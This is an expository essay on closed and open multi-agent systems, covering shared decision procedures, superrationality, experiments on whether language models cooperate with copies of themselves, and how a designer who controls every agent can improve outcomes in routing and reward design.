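# Closed and open multi-agent systems, and how outside agents come to exploit cooperative ones

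## What makes a system of agents closed or open

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that share an environment and affect one another. An agent is anything that takes in information about its situation and then chooses an action, such as a warehouse robot, a program that bids in auctions, or a large language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through software tools and observes the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) requires only that more than one agent operate and that the agents be able to affect what each other does or knows, for which a message or a shared file is enough. The agents can all have the same design, since one specification can run as many instances, each with its own context.

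The designer of a system is the person or organisation that sets it up. An agent's decision procedure, or decision function, is the function it uses to pick a move in each situation it may face. In a closed system, one designer supplies every agent and sets its decision procedure. An open system admits agents that its designer did not build and does not control. These are called outside agents, or outsiders, and the designer neither sets nor fully knows their decision procedures. The designer's own agents are called insiders.

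Many systems contain some agents that the designer controls and others that the designer does not. Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, called these systems partially controlled. They applied to agents a distinction from control theory between events that a designer can control directly and events that the designer cannot. An open system need not be partially controlled. If the operator of an online market supplies no traders, every trader is an outsider and the operator controls only the rules.

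### The prisoner's dilemma and exploitation

The difference between insiders and outsiders matters most where agents could do well by cooperating, but each could do better by failing to cooperate when the others do. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Brafman and Tennenholtz give it the following payoffs, with agent 1's payoff first in each cell.

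| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | -10, 10 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 10, -10 | -5, -5 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets 2 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets -10 by cooperating and -5 by defecting. Agent 1 does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for agent 2. Two agents that each maximise their own payoff therefore get -5 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

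A designer responsible for the whole system looks instead at the combined payoffs in the table, which are 4 for mutual cooperation, 0 when only one agent defects, and -10 for mutual defection. If the agents meet repeatedly in random pairs and all follow the same rule, no rule can give them more than 2 each on average. The designer therefore has good reason to build agents that cooperate, and in a closed system that is enough, because it contains no agent that would defect to get the 10.

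Suppose a second designer, knowing that the insiders cooperate, adds an agent programmed to defect. The newcomer collects 10 from each meeting with an insider, and the insider gets -10 instead of the 2 it would have got from meeting another insider. An outside agent exploits an insider when it profits from the insider's predictable cooperation and leaves it worse off than another insider would have. A faulty outsider that damages insiders but gains nothing is not exploiting them, and neither is an outsider that profits from a trade without making the insider worse off. Brafman and Tennenholtz also point out that the second designer's knowledge comes from the rule that makes the insiders cooperate. Anyone who designs an agent to meet the insiders can use that rule to predict how they will behave.

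### Helpful agents by assumption

Researchers began with closed systems, mostly without noting that they were closed. They worked in distributed artificial intelligence, where the aim was to solve problems using several computers that each held part of the relevant knowledge. *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* (Durfee and Rosenschein, 1994) describes these early researchers as starting from the problem and taking for granted that computers would do what their builders had programmed them to do.

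*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) gives a practical example of this, in which computers in a network (nodes) distribute tasks among themselves without a central controller. A protocol consists of the moves a system allows and the outcomes it assigns to them. The main moves here are announcement, bid and award. A node with a task to assign acts as its manager and broadcasts an announcement containing a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain, and a deadline. Other nodes rank the announcements they receive and bid on tasks that suit them. The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract. The winning node may then split the task and announce the parts as their manager.

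Smith's worked example comes from a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Node 25 can process signals but has no sensors. It announces that it needs signal data from sensor nodes in a given area and asks bidders for their position and the name and type of each sensor. Sensor nodes wait until shortly before the deadline, then bid to the nearest manager they have heard from, because a short distance reduces communication problems. Node 42 replies with its position and three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract for two of them.

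In the contract net, node 25 chooses among bidders based on what they report about themselves, and it pays them nothing. Durfee and Rosenschein remark that no agent there asks why it should do a task for another. Each eligible agent gives an honest estimate of how well it would perform, and the best estimate wins. This is a sensible simplification when all the nodes come from one designer, but an outside agent could win contracts by listing sensors it does not have, or decline all work and still hand out its own tasks.

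Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985), in *Deals Among Rational Agents*, named this habit of the field the benevolent agent assumption. They wrote that virtually all their colleagues had assumed agents with identical or non-conflicting goals, which trade data freely and carry out whatever tasks others request. They dropped the assumption, arguing that it ruled out most of the interactions worth studying. An automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another secretary has to represent its owner's wishes. Autonomous vehicles from two allied armies may have different aims, and even enemy vehicles may both gain by avoiding combat for a while. In all these cases the conflict is only partial, so the agents have room to bargain.

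Rosenschein and Genesereth replaced the common goal with a table of payoffs and a procedure for making deals. Each agent names the set of joint moves it would accept. If one joint move appears in every agent's set, it becomes the deal; if several do, a fair arbiter picks one. All agents must then carry out their part. The procedure still relies on binding promises, which someone has to enforce in a system full of outsiders.

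The contract net went through a similar revision. Sandholm (1993) described its original agents as "totally cooperative" and rebuilt the protocol for delivery companies whose dispatch centres compete. A centre announces a delivery and the most it would pay another centre to take it. Another centre estimates how much the delivery would add to its own route costs and bids that amount if it is below the announced price. The first centre accepts the cheapest bid if it is less than what it would save by not making the delivery. Each contract should then benefit both companies by their own estimates, so neither has to be helpful. The protocol still requires some trust, because Sandholm's centres bid their estimated cost only because their bidding algorithm makes them, and a company that wrote its own algorithm might ask for more.

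Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, reports a dispute over whether benevolence was a defect. One camp held that shared goals were contrived and that autonomous agents must come to cooperate out of self-interest. The other replied that the agents were artificial anyway, so their builders could give them common goals if they liked. That reply is sound when the same people build all the agents but doesn't apply to an agent that somebody else built, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

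### How much one designer must fix

Durfee and Rosenschein considered three assumptions that might separate the older, cooperative research from the newer work on self-interested agents. The benevolence assumption is that agents help each other whenever they can. The common goals assumption is that they all value the same outcome of their joint activity, which would explain why they help. The difficulty with common goals is deciding at what level the goals must agree. Two teams both want to hold a match, but each wants to win it. Agents that represent the two sides in a labour dispute both want a contract but disagree about nearly everything in it.

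The centralized designer assumption is that one designer is responsible for all the agents, and it leads to the other two assumptions. The designer builds his or her own goals into every agent, so the agents have goals in common. Because the designer cares how the system works as a whole, he or she will probably make each agent helpful to the rest. The designer can also adjust the agents' preferences to one another and standardise how they express them. Billhardt, Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities*, make the stronger claim that full control by a single designer implies benevolent agents, since the designer can give each agent whatever local goals serve the system.

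The weaker wording seems right, because a single designer can build agents that compete and sometimes has reason to. Billhardt and colleagues, for example, assign ambulances by simulating auctions in a setting they call primarily closed. The designer chose this competition as a method of calculation and could remove it. Agents from separate designers may also happen to share a goal, so a shared goal doesn't show that a system has a single designer.

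Durfee and Rosenschein could not settle how much of an agent the common designer has to specify, from a single shared element of design to every detail. Their test case was the social law, a restriction on conduct that the designer builds into the insiders and expects others to follow, such as a traffic rule for robots. Suppose every agent in a society obeys the designer's laws, but very different agents come and go, each pursuing its own plans and goals within those laws. One could argue either that this society has a common designer or that it is open. They concluded that the classification would stay arbitrary until somebody stated which aspects of an agent the common designer must dictate. Observing how the agents behave does not settle the classification, because well-meaning agents also distract each other and work at cross purposes.

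The definitions above give one way to answer these questions, which is to draw the line at the decision procedure. By that standard the law-abiding society is open, because the law excludes some moves but other people's agents choose among the rest. The reason for this stipulation is that a designer who knows only an agent's goals, or only the rules it obeys, often cannot tell which move it will make. The agents in a closed system can still differ from one another. The theorems that assume common behaviour, meaning that all agents in an interaction use the same decision procedure, therefore require more than a single designer.

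### Ownership, readable code and membership

Three other properties often pass for openness or closure, and each can vary independently of who fixes the decision procedures.

Ownership is the easiest to confuse with design. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents have in common, beginning with systems in which one organisation governs every agent. That organisation may lack the expertise to build agents and instead buy them as a service from a specialist supplier. It can switch them off and limit their permissions, but the supplier has determined much of how they make decisions. Agents can also share a design but have different owners, as when a manufacturer sells the same robot to two rival companies. Among language-model agents, ownership and design coincide most closely in groups that a developer assembles within a single software framework. *Toward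 a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) classes these as closed ecosystems and notes that they assume trust between agents. Outside agents can still turn up unannounced. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that consumers' personal agents were beginning to use companies' customer services.

Whether a system is open does not depend on whether its agents can read each other's code. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) defines an "open-source agent" as a program whose source code other programs can read. Separate designers each choose a program, and each program reads the other's code before it moves. The system is open because neither designer controls the other's agent. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), defection is the dominant choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma when the players are opaque to each other, but programs that read each other's code can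 cooperate without exposing themselves to exploitation. In a closed system, the agents may have no access to one another's code, even though their designer knows how they decide.

Uses of "open" and "closed" differ most over membership. In much of the technical literature, a system is open if agents can come and go, whoever built them. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) defines a closed system as one in which all agents start together and their number stays constant. *Fundamental Performance Limitations for Average Consensus in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a control theory paper, uses "open" in the same way and gives the example of vehicles joining and leaving a stretch of road. *PLATO* (2026) lists two further forms of openness, one in which tasks appear and disappear and another in which the agents' goals or capabilities change.

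The contract net shows why membership and design need separate names. A new node could join Smith's network by listening for announcements and bidding, without notifying the others. Membership was therefore open, but the design was closed because every node followed the same protocol and was meant to cooperate. A fixed group of trading programs from five rival banks would have closed membership and an open design. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of security in systems of language-model agents, that many of the settings researchers evaluate keep features such as membership fixed throughout a run, whereas deployed systems may create new agents as they go. A test with fixed membership cannot show how a system copes with arrivals and departures, but it can show how agents that share a design fare against one built by an outsider, if the group includes one.

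Openness comes in degrees on any of these readings. Jamroga, Męski and Szreter (2013), in *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems*, count a system as open if an agent can join or leave without any change to the design of the rest, and measure the degree by the complexity of the smallest change to the model needed to add or remove an agent. Different versions of the same textbook problem varied widely on this scale. The scale measures how hard it is to admit a newcomer, but not whose interests the newcomer serves. For Billhardt and colleagues, the degree depends on how much control the designer has over the parts. They consider a taxi fleet more open than an ambulance service because the fleet's rules do not fully determine what drivers do, and its coordinator has to influence them with incentives.

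## How identical decision procedures produce cooperation

The deals that Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed for self-interested agents require a way to negotiate and someone to enforce the result. With Matthew Ginsberg, they also studied agents that cannot communicate, in a 1984 report and in *Cooperation Without Communication* (1986). Such agents can still cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, each for its own benefit, if they all use the same decision procedure. The short proof treats rationality as a property of a whole procedure, rather than of a single move as is usual in game theory.

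### Judging the procedure instead of the move

A game in this model consists of a set of agents, each agent's legal moves, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of moves. A decision procedure must return a legal move for every game the agent could face, so it is more like a program than a plan for one occasion.

A decision procedure is irrational if some other procedure does at least as well in every game and better in at least one. But how well a procedure does depends on how the other agents behave, which this definition doesn't specify. The answer to the prisoner's dilemma depends entirely on what one assumes about their behavior.

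Under independent behaviour, each agent treats the others' moves as fixed, regardless of its own move. A procedure that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma is then irrational, because an otherwise identical procedure that defects in that game gets a higher payoff whatever the other agent does, as the earlier table shows. The same reasoning applies to the other agent, so both defect.

Under common behaviour, all the agents use the same decision procedure, so an agent considering a different one must assume that the others would use it too.

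### The cooperation theorem

Under common behaviour, a rational procedure has to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. For any procedure P that defects there, there is a procedure Q that cooperates there and agrees with P in every other game. In those other games, all the agents make the same moves under Q as under P, so each gets the same payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents use the same procedure, so each gets -5 under P, when both defect, and 2 under Q, when both cooperate. Q does at least as well as P in every game and better in one, so P is irrational.

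The proof relies on a shared procedure at the step "because its counterpart also uses Q". If the procedure isn't shared, an agent that switches from P to Q may face a counterpart that still uses P, and the agent that switched then gets -10. The proof does not cover that case, because it compares a world in which everyone uses P with a world in which everyone uses Q.

The proof also relies on the symmetry of the game. Both agents have the same two moves and face the same payoffs, so the shared procedure receives the same input for each agent and returns the same move. That eliminates the two outcomes in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, leaving only 2 each or -5 each. An agent that cares only about its own payoff prefers 2, so it cooperates. This is the main difference from the benevolent agent assumption, under which agents help because their builders made them helpful.

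### When the agents have different roles

Most games look different to agents in different roles. In these games, a change to the shared procedure may help an agent in one role and hurt it in another, so comparing P and Q is less decisive. Ginsberg's *Decision Procedures* (1985) covers these games with a theorem about Pareto-optimal outcomes. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other combination of moves would give some agent more without giving another less.

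The theorem shows that a rational shared procedure leads to Pareto-optimal outcomes if two conditions hold besides common behaviour. First, all the agents must expect the same distribution of games, so that none is more likely than the others to get a favourable role. Second, no game may have an ambiguous symmetry, in which agents whose positions look identical would have to make different moves to do well.

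When agents share a rational decision procedure, no other combination of moves should benefit one of them without harming another. If some game had such a combination, a revised procedure could give each agent its move from that combination according to its role. An agent using the revised procedure would do better in at least one role and no worse in any other, so the original procedure would be irrational. This argument requires all the agents to switch procedures together, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The revised procedure must also be able to give each agent the right move, which an ambiguous symmetry would prevent.

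The shared distribution of games matters because games often have several Pareto-optimal outcomes, each favouring a different agent. Agents that expect the same games in the same proportions rank procedures by the same average payoff, so they have a common reason to choose the same one.

Ginsberg's example is two processors that share one accelerator, a piece of hardware that speeds up some calculations. Suppose the accelerator can serve only one processor at a time. It would save processor A 10 seconds or processor B 4 seconds, but if both request it at once, each loses 2 seconds. The seconds saved with these illustrative numbers are as follows, with A's figure first.

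| | B requests | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A requests** | -2, -2 | 10, 0 |
| **A waits** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |

A should request the accelerator if B waits and wait if B requests it, and the same is true for B, so neither move is dominant. Processors that reason independently have two good outcomes and no way to agree on one, so they may collide.

Now both processors follow the same procedure. Each requests the accelerator if its own job would gain more from it than the other job would, and otherwise waits. A requests, B waits, and together they save 10 seconds. They make different moves because the procedure receives different inputs on each processor. The procedure requires both processors to know how much time each job would save.

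B saves no time in this game. It would have preferred the opposite rule, which lets the job with less to gain go first and would have saved it 4 seconds. Both rules lead to Pareto-optimal outcomes in this game. But if each processor is equally likely to have the larger job in each game, the first rule saves each of them an average of 5 seconds per game, and the second only 2. Both processors therefore prefer the first rule before they know which job they will get. A designer responsible for the whole system would also choose that rule, because it yields the larger combined saving. If A always had the larger job, the condition on the distribution of games would fail, and B would have no selfish reason to accept the rule.

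### Where identical agents do badly

Suppose next that the accelerator would save each processor 10 seconds. Their positions are now indistinguishable, so the shared procedure must return the same move to both. Either both request the accelerator and lose 2 seconds, or both wait and save nothing. If only one requested it, that processor would save 10 seconds without delaying the other, but no procedure of this kind can produce that outcome.

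*Superrational types* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2018) gives the simplest version of the problem. Two players each choose a or b, and each gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Identical players who reason identically make the same choice, so they always get 0. They cannot reach the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of moves where no player could gain by changing its own move alone, because in this game those are the outcomes where the choices differ. Two agents from separate designers might reach one by luck.

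A shared procedure can recover part of the loss by returning a probability instead of a definite move. In Tohmé and Viglizzo's game, the best shared probability is one half for each choice, which gives each player an expected payoff of 1/2. If each of the two processors requests the accelerator with probability p, each saves 10p(1 - p) - 2p² seconds on average. This average is highest when p is 5/12, at about 2.1 seconds each, compared with 5 seconds each if they could take turns. Randomising works only if each copy draws its own random numbers, since two copies with the same random seed would make the same draw and therefore the same choice.

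Removing the symmetry is usually better. If the procedure can read the processors' serial numbers, the one with the lower number can go first. Both processors still run the same procedure, but with different inputs. The same remedy works for a well-known game in which two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. A procedure that uses only the payoffs can have both players choose their own favourite or both choose the other's, and either way they end up apart. If it can also read the names of the events, the rule "go to whichever comes first in the alphabet" brings them together.

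Another limit of the Pareto-optimality theorem is that it doesn't guarantee any agent a minimum payoff. Pareto optimality means only that no agent could do better without another doing worse. In the original prisoner's dilemma, an outcome of 10 for one agent and -10 for the other is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped the loser would hurt the winner. A shared procedure avoids this outcome only because the game is symmetric.

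The game stops being symmetric if agent 1 gets 20, instead of 10, when it defects against a cooperator. The combined payoff in that cell rises to 10, compared with 4 for mutual cooperation, so a procedure that maximises the average over both roles will now have agent 1 defect and agent 2 cooperate. An agent that is equally likely to hold either role averages 5 per game, against 2 under mutual cooperation, so it benefits in the long run. But an agent that plays only once, as agent 2, gets -10 with no compensation. This may be acceptable to a designer who owns both agents, but customers who each rent one might object.

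### Superrationality

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, reached the same conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma at about the same time by a different route. His players are separate people who have only good reasoning in common, not a shared program. He set out the idea and named it superrationality in a June 1983 column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985).

Hofstadter argues that if reasoning alone determines the right move, all ideal reasoners in the same situation must choose the same move, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39. A player who sees this knows that rational players will either all cooperate or all defect. Each player does better if all cooperate, so each cooperates. Hofstadter adds that the players must rely on one another to see this, and to rely on one another in the same way, and so on without end. Reasoners who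 rely on one another like this are called superrational.

Hofstadter tested the idea on twenty friends. Each chose once, without consulting anyone, whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid $3 each and mutual defection $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15.

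Even the six cooperators provide little support for the theory. One of them flipped a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would feel better with the smaller sum earned by cooperating, and another man did not want a journal to record him as a defector. One of the defectors, Scott Buresh, came closer to the intended reasoning. He assumed that the others thought as he did, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and estimated that six or seven people would cooperate. But he then treated that number as fixed, as though his own choice were separate from theirs, and defecting is the best reply to any fixed number of cooperators.

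Hofstadter also considered symmetric games in which someone has to act differently from the rest. In his Platonia dilemma, twenty people may each claim a billion dollars by telegram, but nobody gets anything if more than one telegram arrives. If all of them send a telegram, or none does, the prize is lost. His solution is for each person to send one with probability 1/20. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then about 38%, and each person's chance of winning is slightly less than 2%.

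Tohmé and Viglizzo later made the concept precise. They call an action superrationally justifiable if it gives every player the highest payoff available when all players choose alike. Every symmetric game has at least one such action, but other games may have none. In the game about boxing and ballet, one player does best if both choose boxing and the other if both choose ballet. Tohmé and Viglizzo also consider the case where both players choose boxing with the same probability, and give 1/3 and 2/3 as the best probabilities for the two players. Those are actually the worst probabilities, but the players do disagree about which is best. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) extends superrational thinking to games without symmetry, still on the premise that all players apply the same logical laws to the same assumptions.

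A shared decision procedure is more flexible because it can assign different moves to different roles, as it did with the accelerator. Superrational players in unequal roles have to agree on how to divide the gains. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) points out that this turns cooperation into a negotiation, because agents in non-symmetric positions can disagree about who should get most of the benefit. They don't need to negotiate if, as Ginsberg requires, all agents expect the same distribution of games.

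The more important difference is that the model of decision procedures assumes common behaviour, and a designer can make that assumption true, while Hofstadter's players have to infer it. That inference is fragile. *Anthropic decision theory* finds strong arguments for superrationality among strictly identical agents who know that they are identical, but holds that it breaks down if either condition fails. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) calls it controversial, "to say the least", that knowing one another to be similarly capable thinkers should be enough.

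Hofstadter himself describes how the inference can fail, using a game that his friend Bob Wolf invented. Twenty people each sit alone in front of a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining seems the obvious choice, but a player who wonders whether someone else might waver is already wavering, and must suppose that the others are too, which makes pushing look safer. Hofstadter calls this reverberant doubt, and cleverer players may reach it sooner. It doesn't affect a group of programs whose designer has fixed their procedure in advance.

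### Whether one choice can affect another

Sidney Nagel, another of the friends who defected, gave the standard objection, "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does." If the other player's move does not depend on mine, I should treat it as settled, and then defecting earns me more. Philosophers call this general position causal decision theory. Under it, an agent should consider only the effects of its choice and ignore any mere correlation between that choice and someone else's.

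Hofstadter agrees that there is no causal influence. He imagines the other players' answers already sealed in envelopes. A player who changes her mind cannot change those answers, but she should revise her estimate of them, because the argument that persuaded her has presumably persuaded the others too. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) makes the same point more formally, stating that the players' reasoning correlates because it is identical, without any causal effect in either direction. This is close to evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome.

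*Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* also argues that the case for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma mistakes a conclusion of the analysis, that two rational players will make the same move, for an assumption about how they behave. On the standard analysis, they make the same move because each has separately found that she does better by defecting. Neither is therefore entitled to assume that if she had cooperated, the other would have too.

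This objection is strong against Hofstadter, who derives the players' sameness from their rationality. It is much weaker against the theorem about decision procedures, which assumes that sameness. Whether the theorem applies to a given system depends on whether the assumption is true there, and the designer of a closed system can make it true.

The designer's position also answers the causal objection that an agent choosing a move during play cannot change its counterpart's move. A designer who installs one procedure in both agents causes both moves with a single choice. If the procedure is to cooperate, each agent gets 2, and if it is to defect, each gets -5. Someone who fully accepts causal decision theory can therefore build cooperative agents for purely causal reasons. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) points out that people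 who design AI systems have to specify where one agent ends and another begins. Copies of one program may count as separate agents when they act, even though one designer decided how they would all act.

That reply settles what a designer should build, but not what a rational agent should do when nobody has designed its counterpart. It also shows that common behaviour alone does not produce cooperation. Suppose a designer gives both agents the same causal decision theory and lets each choose its own move. Common behaviour holds because the agents share a decision procedure, yet both defect. Their procedure is irrational according to the theorem, but they will keep using it until the designer replaces it.

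### Copies and near-copies of language models

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma when told how similar the other player is to them. The models played first with no mention of similarity, then with a stated similarity score between 0% and 100%. Without a score, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. At a score of 100%, six of the nine cooperated in all ten trials, and each of these six had switched to full cooperation at a score between 60% and 80%.

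GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score, including 100%. It tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision maker over whom it had no control, which is the causal objection again. Copies of that model in a closed system would share a way of deciding but would not cooperate in this game unless their designer instructed them differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved more oddly. It cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so in 70% of trials, and it never cooperated at a score of 100%.

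The models that cooperated seem to have done so out of self-interest. Kundu and colleagues had another model classify the reasons in their written reasoning. Maximising one's own payoff was important throughout, concern for total welfare was mostly absent, and superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of cases. These results fit the theorem better than they fit the benevolent agent assumption.

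At scores below 100%, an agent must assume what its counterpart does when the two differ. Many of the models treated the score as the probability, q, that the other player would make the same move. If the counterpart otherwise makes the opposite move, the payoffs in the earlier table give an average of 2q - 10(1 - q) for cooperating and -5q + 10(1 - q) for defecting, so cooperation is better once q exceeds about 74%. But the models more often assumed that a counterpart that did not copy them would simply defect. In that case defecting always yields -5, and cooperation is better once q exceeds about 42%. Two agents given the same score between these thresholds can therefore choose differently.

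Kundu and colleagues also worked out how far cooperation can degrade when agents are similar but not identical. In their model, b is the probability that another agent would copy a given agent's change of strategy. At b = 0 the theory reduces to the Nash equilibrium. At b = 1 the agents must play whichever shared strategy is best for all of them, much as under common behaviour. For values in between, if an equilibrium exists, its payoff falls short of that best by at most a fraction 1 - bⁿ⁻¹ of the payoff range, where n is the number of agents. With b at 0.95, this limit is 5% of the range for two agents but 37% for ten, so a resemblance close enough for a pair may guarantee little in a larger group. The models also had much more difficulty cooperating in games with more than two players.

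Exact copies are rare in practice. Kundu and colleagues count two agents as exact copies only if they have the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and prompts. A designer who controls every agent can meet these conditions, though doing so may be inconvenient if the agents have different jobs. Nobody can meet them for agents from different companies. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation varies across providers and generations of models.

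A stated score is also no substitute for a shared design. Kundu and colleagues told the models that some of the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which carry no information about how anyone plays the prisoner's dilemma. Of the five models in that test, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised those scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

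## What control of every agent buys, and where it stops

A designer who writes every agent's decision procedure can do more than make agents cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Every multi-agent system has a protocol, which defines the moves agents may make, and strategies, which determine how each agent chooses among them. The designer of an open system sets the protocol and must ensure that the owners of outside agents gain by behaving as the designer hopes. The designer of a closed system sets both, so no agent needs a selfish reason to comply. For example, Sandholm's protocol can safely rely on honest bids if one company writes the bidding algorithm for every delivery centre.

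Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, contrast the designer with an antitrust regulator, who can only add penalties to whatever companies already want. The designer has no prior wants to work around, because "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal". They conclude that such a designer doesn't need auctions or other mechanisms that reward honesty.

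### Two roads

An example named after the economist Arthur Pigou shows how much this freedom can be worth. Many drivers make the same journey, and each can take a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road takes an hour however many drivers use it. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour with half the traffic and an hour with all of it.

The narrow road is faster as long as anyone is on the wide road, so selfish drivers all end up on the narrow road and each takes an hour. A designer who controls every car can choose the fraction x that takes the narrow road. The average journey is then (1 - x) + x² hours, which is lowest when x is 1/2. Half the cars take an hour and the other half take half an hour, so the average is 3/4 of an hour.

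No car takes longer than it did under selfish driving, yet selfish drivers would not stick to this arrangement. Anyone on the wide road could save half an hour by switching, and drivers would keep switching until the saving was gone. The cars in a controlled fleet stay where the designer sends them. If the fleet is only part of the traffic, the designer has to allow for how the other drivers respond.

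The ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to the lowest possible total is called the price of anarchy, and here it is 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (2001) that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a network where each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic and each driver is a negligible part of that traffic. Controlling every driver in such a network can therefore cut total travel time by at most a quarter.

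The saving can be much larger if congestion sets in more abruptly. Roughgarden (2007), in *Routing Games*, changes the narrow road's travel time from x to xᵖ. With p = 10, the narrow road is very quick until it is almost full. The best plan sends about 21% of the cars by the wide road and averages about 0.28 hours per car, while selfish drivers still take an hour. As p grows, the ratio of the selfish drivers' average time to the best plan's grows without limit.

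Control also protects a fleet from Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone slower. In Roughgarden's version, each of two routes has one stretch that takes an hour and another that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Selfish drivers split evenly between the routes, and the journey takes an hour and a half. A new link that takes no time then joins the middles of the two routes. Every driver uses it to combine the two stretches that can become congested, and the journey rises to two hours. A fleet's designer can avoid this delay by leaving the link unused.

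All these comparisons assume that selfish drivers settle into an equilibrium. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) prove in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that agents using standard learning methods may never reach one if they respond strongly to the delays they experience. Suppose two identical roads each take xᵖ hours to travel, where x is the share of traffic on that road. An even split takes (1/2)ᵖ hours, but if all the traffic keeps swinging from one road to the other, every journey takes an hour, 2ᵖ times as long. The usual proofs that learners settle down require them to adjust in very small steps. A designer can impose small steps on every insider, but those agents will then react slowly when conditions change.

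### Giving each agent its own objective

Dividing cars between two roads takes one line of algebra, but in a large network the designer may have no practical way to send each agent an instruction, or no model accurate enough to work out what the instructions should be. Wolpert and Tumer propose letting each agent learn by reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The designer then has to choose rewards that lead the agents to a good result for the whole system.

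A small version of Pigou's example shows why the choice matters. Ten cars must each use either a wide road, which always takes 10 minutes, or a narrow road, which takes one minute for each car on it.

| Cars on the narrow road | Minutes each of them takes | Total minutes for all ten cars | Minutes the last car to join adds to the narrow road's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 76 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 9 |
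| 6 | 6 | 76 | 11 |
| 9 | 9 | 91 | 17 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 19 |

The lowest total travel time is 75 minutes, with five cars on each road. If each car's reward depends only on its own travel time, cars keep moving to the narrow road until nine or ten are on it, because even the ninth car takes 9 minutes there instead of 10 on the other road.

Wolpert and Tumer's solution is the difference utility, which they call the "wonderful life utility" after Frank Capra's film. An agent's reward is the value of the whole system minus the value the system would have without that agent. If G is the system's value, z is what all the agents do, and z₋ᵢ is the same with agent i removed, the reward is

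Dᵢ = G(z) - G(z₋ᵢ).

Let G be minus the total travel time. A car on the wide road adds 10 minutes to the total, so its reward is -10. The fifth car on the narrow road takes 5 minutes and delays four others by a minute each, so its reward is -9, which is better than the wide road's -10. A sixth car would take 6 minutes and delay five others by a minute each, for a reward of -11, so it stays on the wide road. When each car pursues its own reward, the total travel time is 75 minutes.

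The method works because G(z₋ᵢ) does not depend on what agent i does. When agent i changes its move and the others keep theirs, Dᵢ and G change by the same amount, so the agent cannot raise its own reward by lowering the value of the system.

Roughgarden describes the equivalent for continuous traffic. If drivers on the narrow road faced a cost of 2x instead of x, to account for the delay they cause, selfish drivers would split evenly. On a public road, somebody would have to collect the extra x as a toll. In a closed system, it is only a number in a program and nobody has to pay it, so it doesn't matter that the ten cars' rewards add up to -95 although their total travel time is 75 minutes.

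A simpler reward would give every agent the value of the whole system. That also gives no agent a reason to harm the rest, but agents learn poorly from it. Suppose a car stays on the wide road while three others try the narrow one, raising its traffic from five cars to eight. The total rises from 75 minutes to 84, so the car that stayed put gets a worse reward even though it made a good decision. Its difference utility would still be -10. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* explains that subtracting the second term removes much of the noise from other agents' activity. Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, reports that in many experiments rewards of this kind raised the system's value by up to orders of magnitude compared with giving every agent the system's value.

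Rewards that never conflict with the system's value can still leave agents stuck. Suppose two robots can each do a small job worth 1, or carry a heavy table together for a value of 10. A robot that goes to the table alone achieves nothing. If both are doing small jobs, the system's value is 2. If one moved to the table, the value would fall to 1, so neither moves. Wolpert notes that, in general, no agent at equilibrium can improve the system's value alone, but several agents changing together might. The robots could escape if they judged a shared procedure as a whole, as Ginsberg's agents do.

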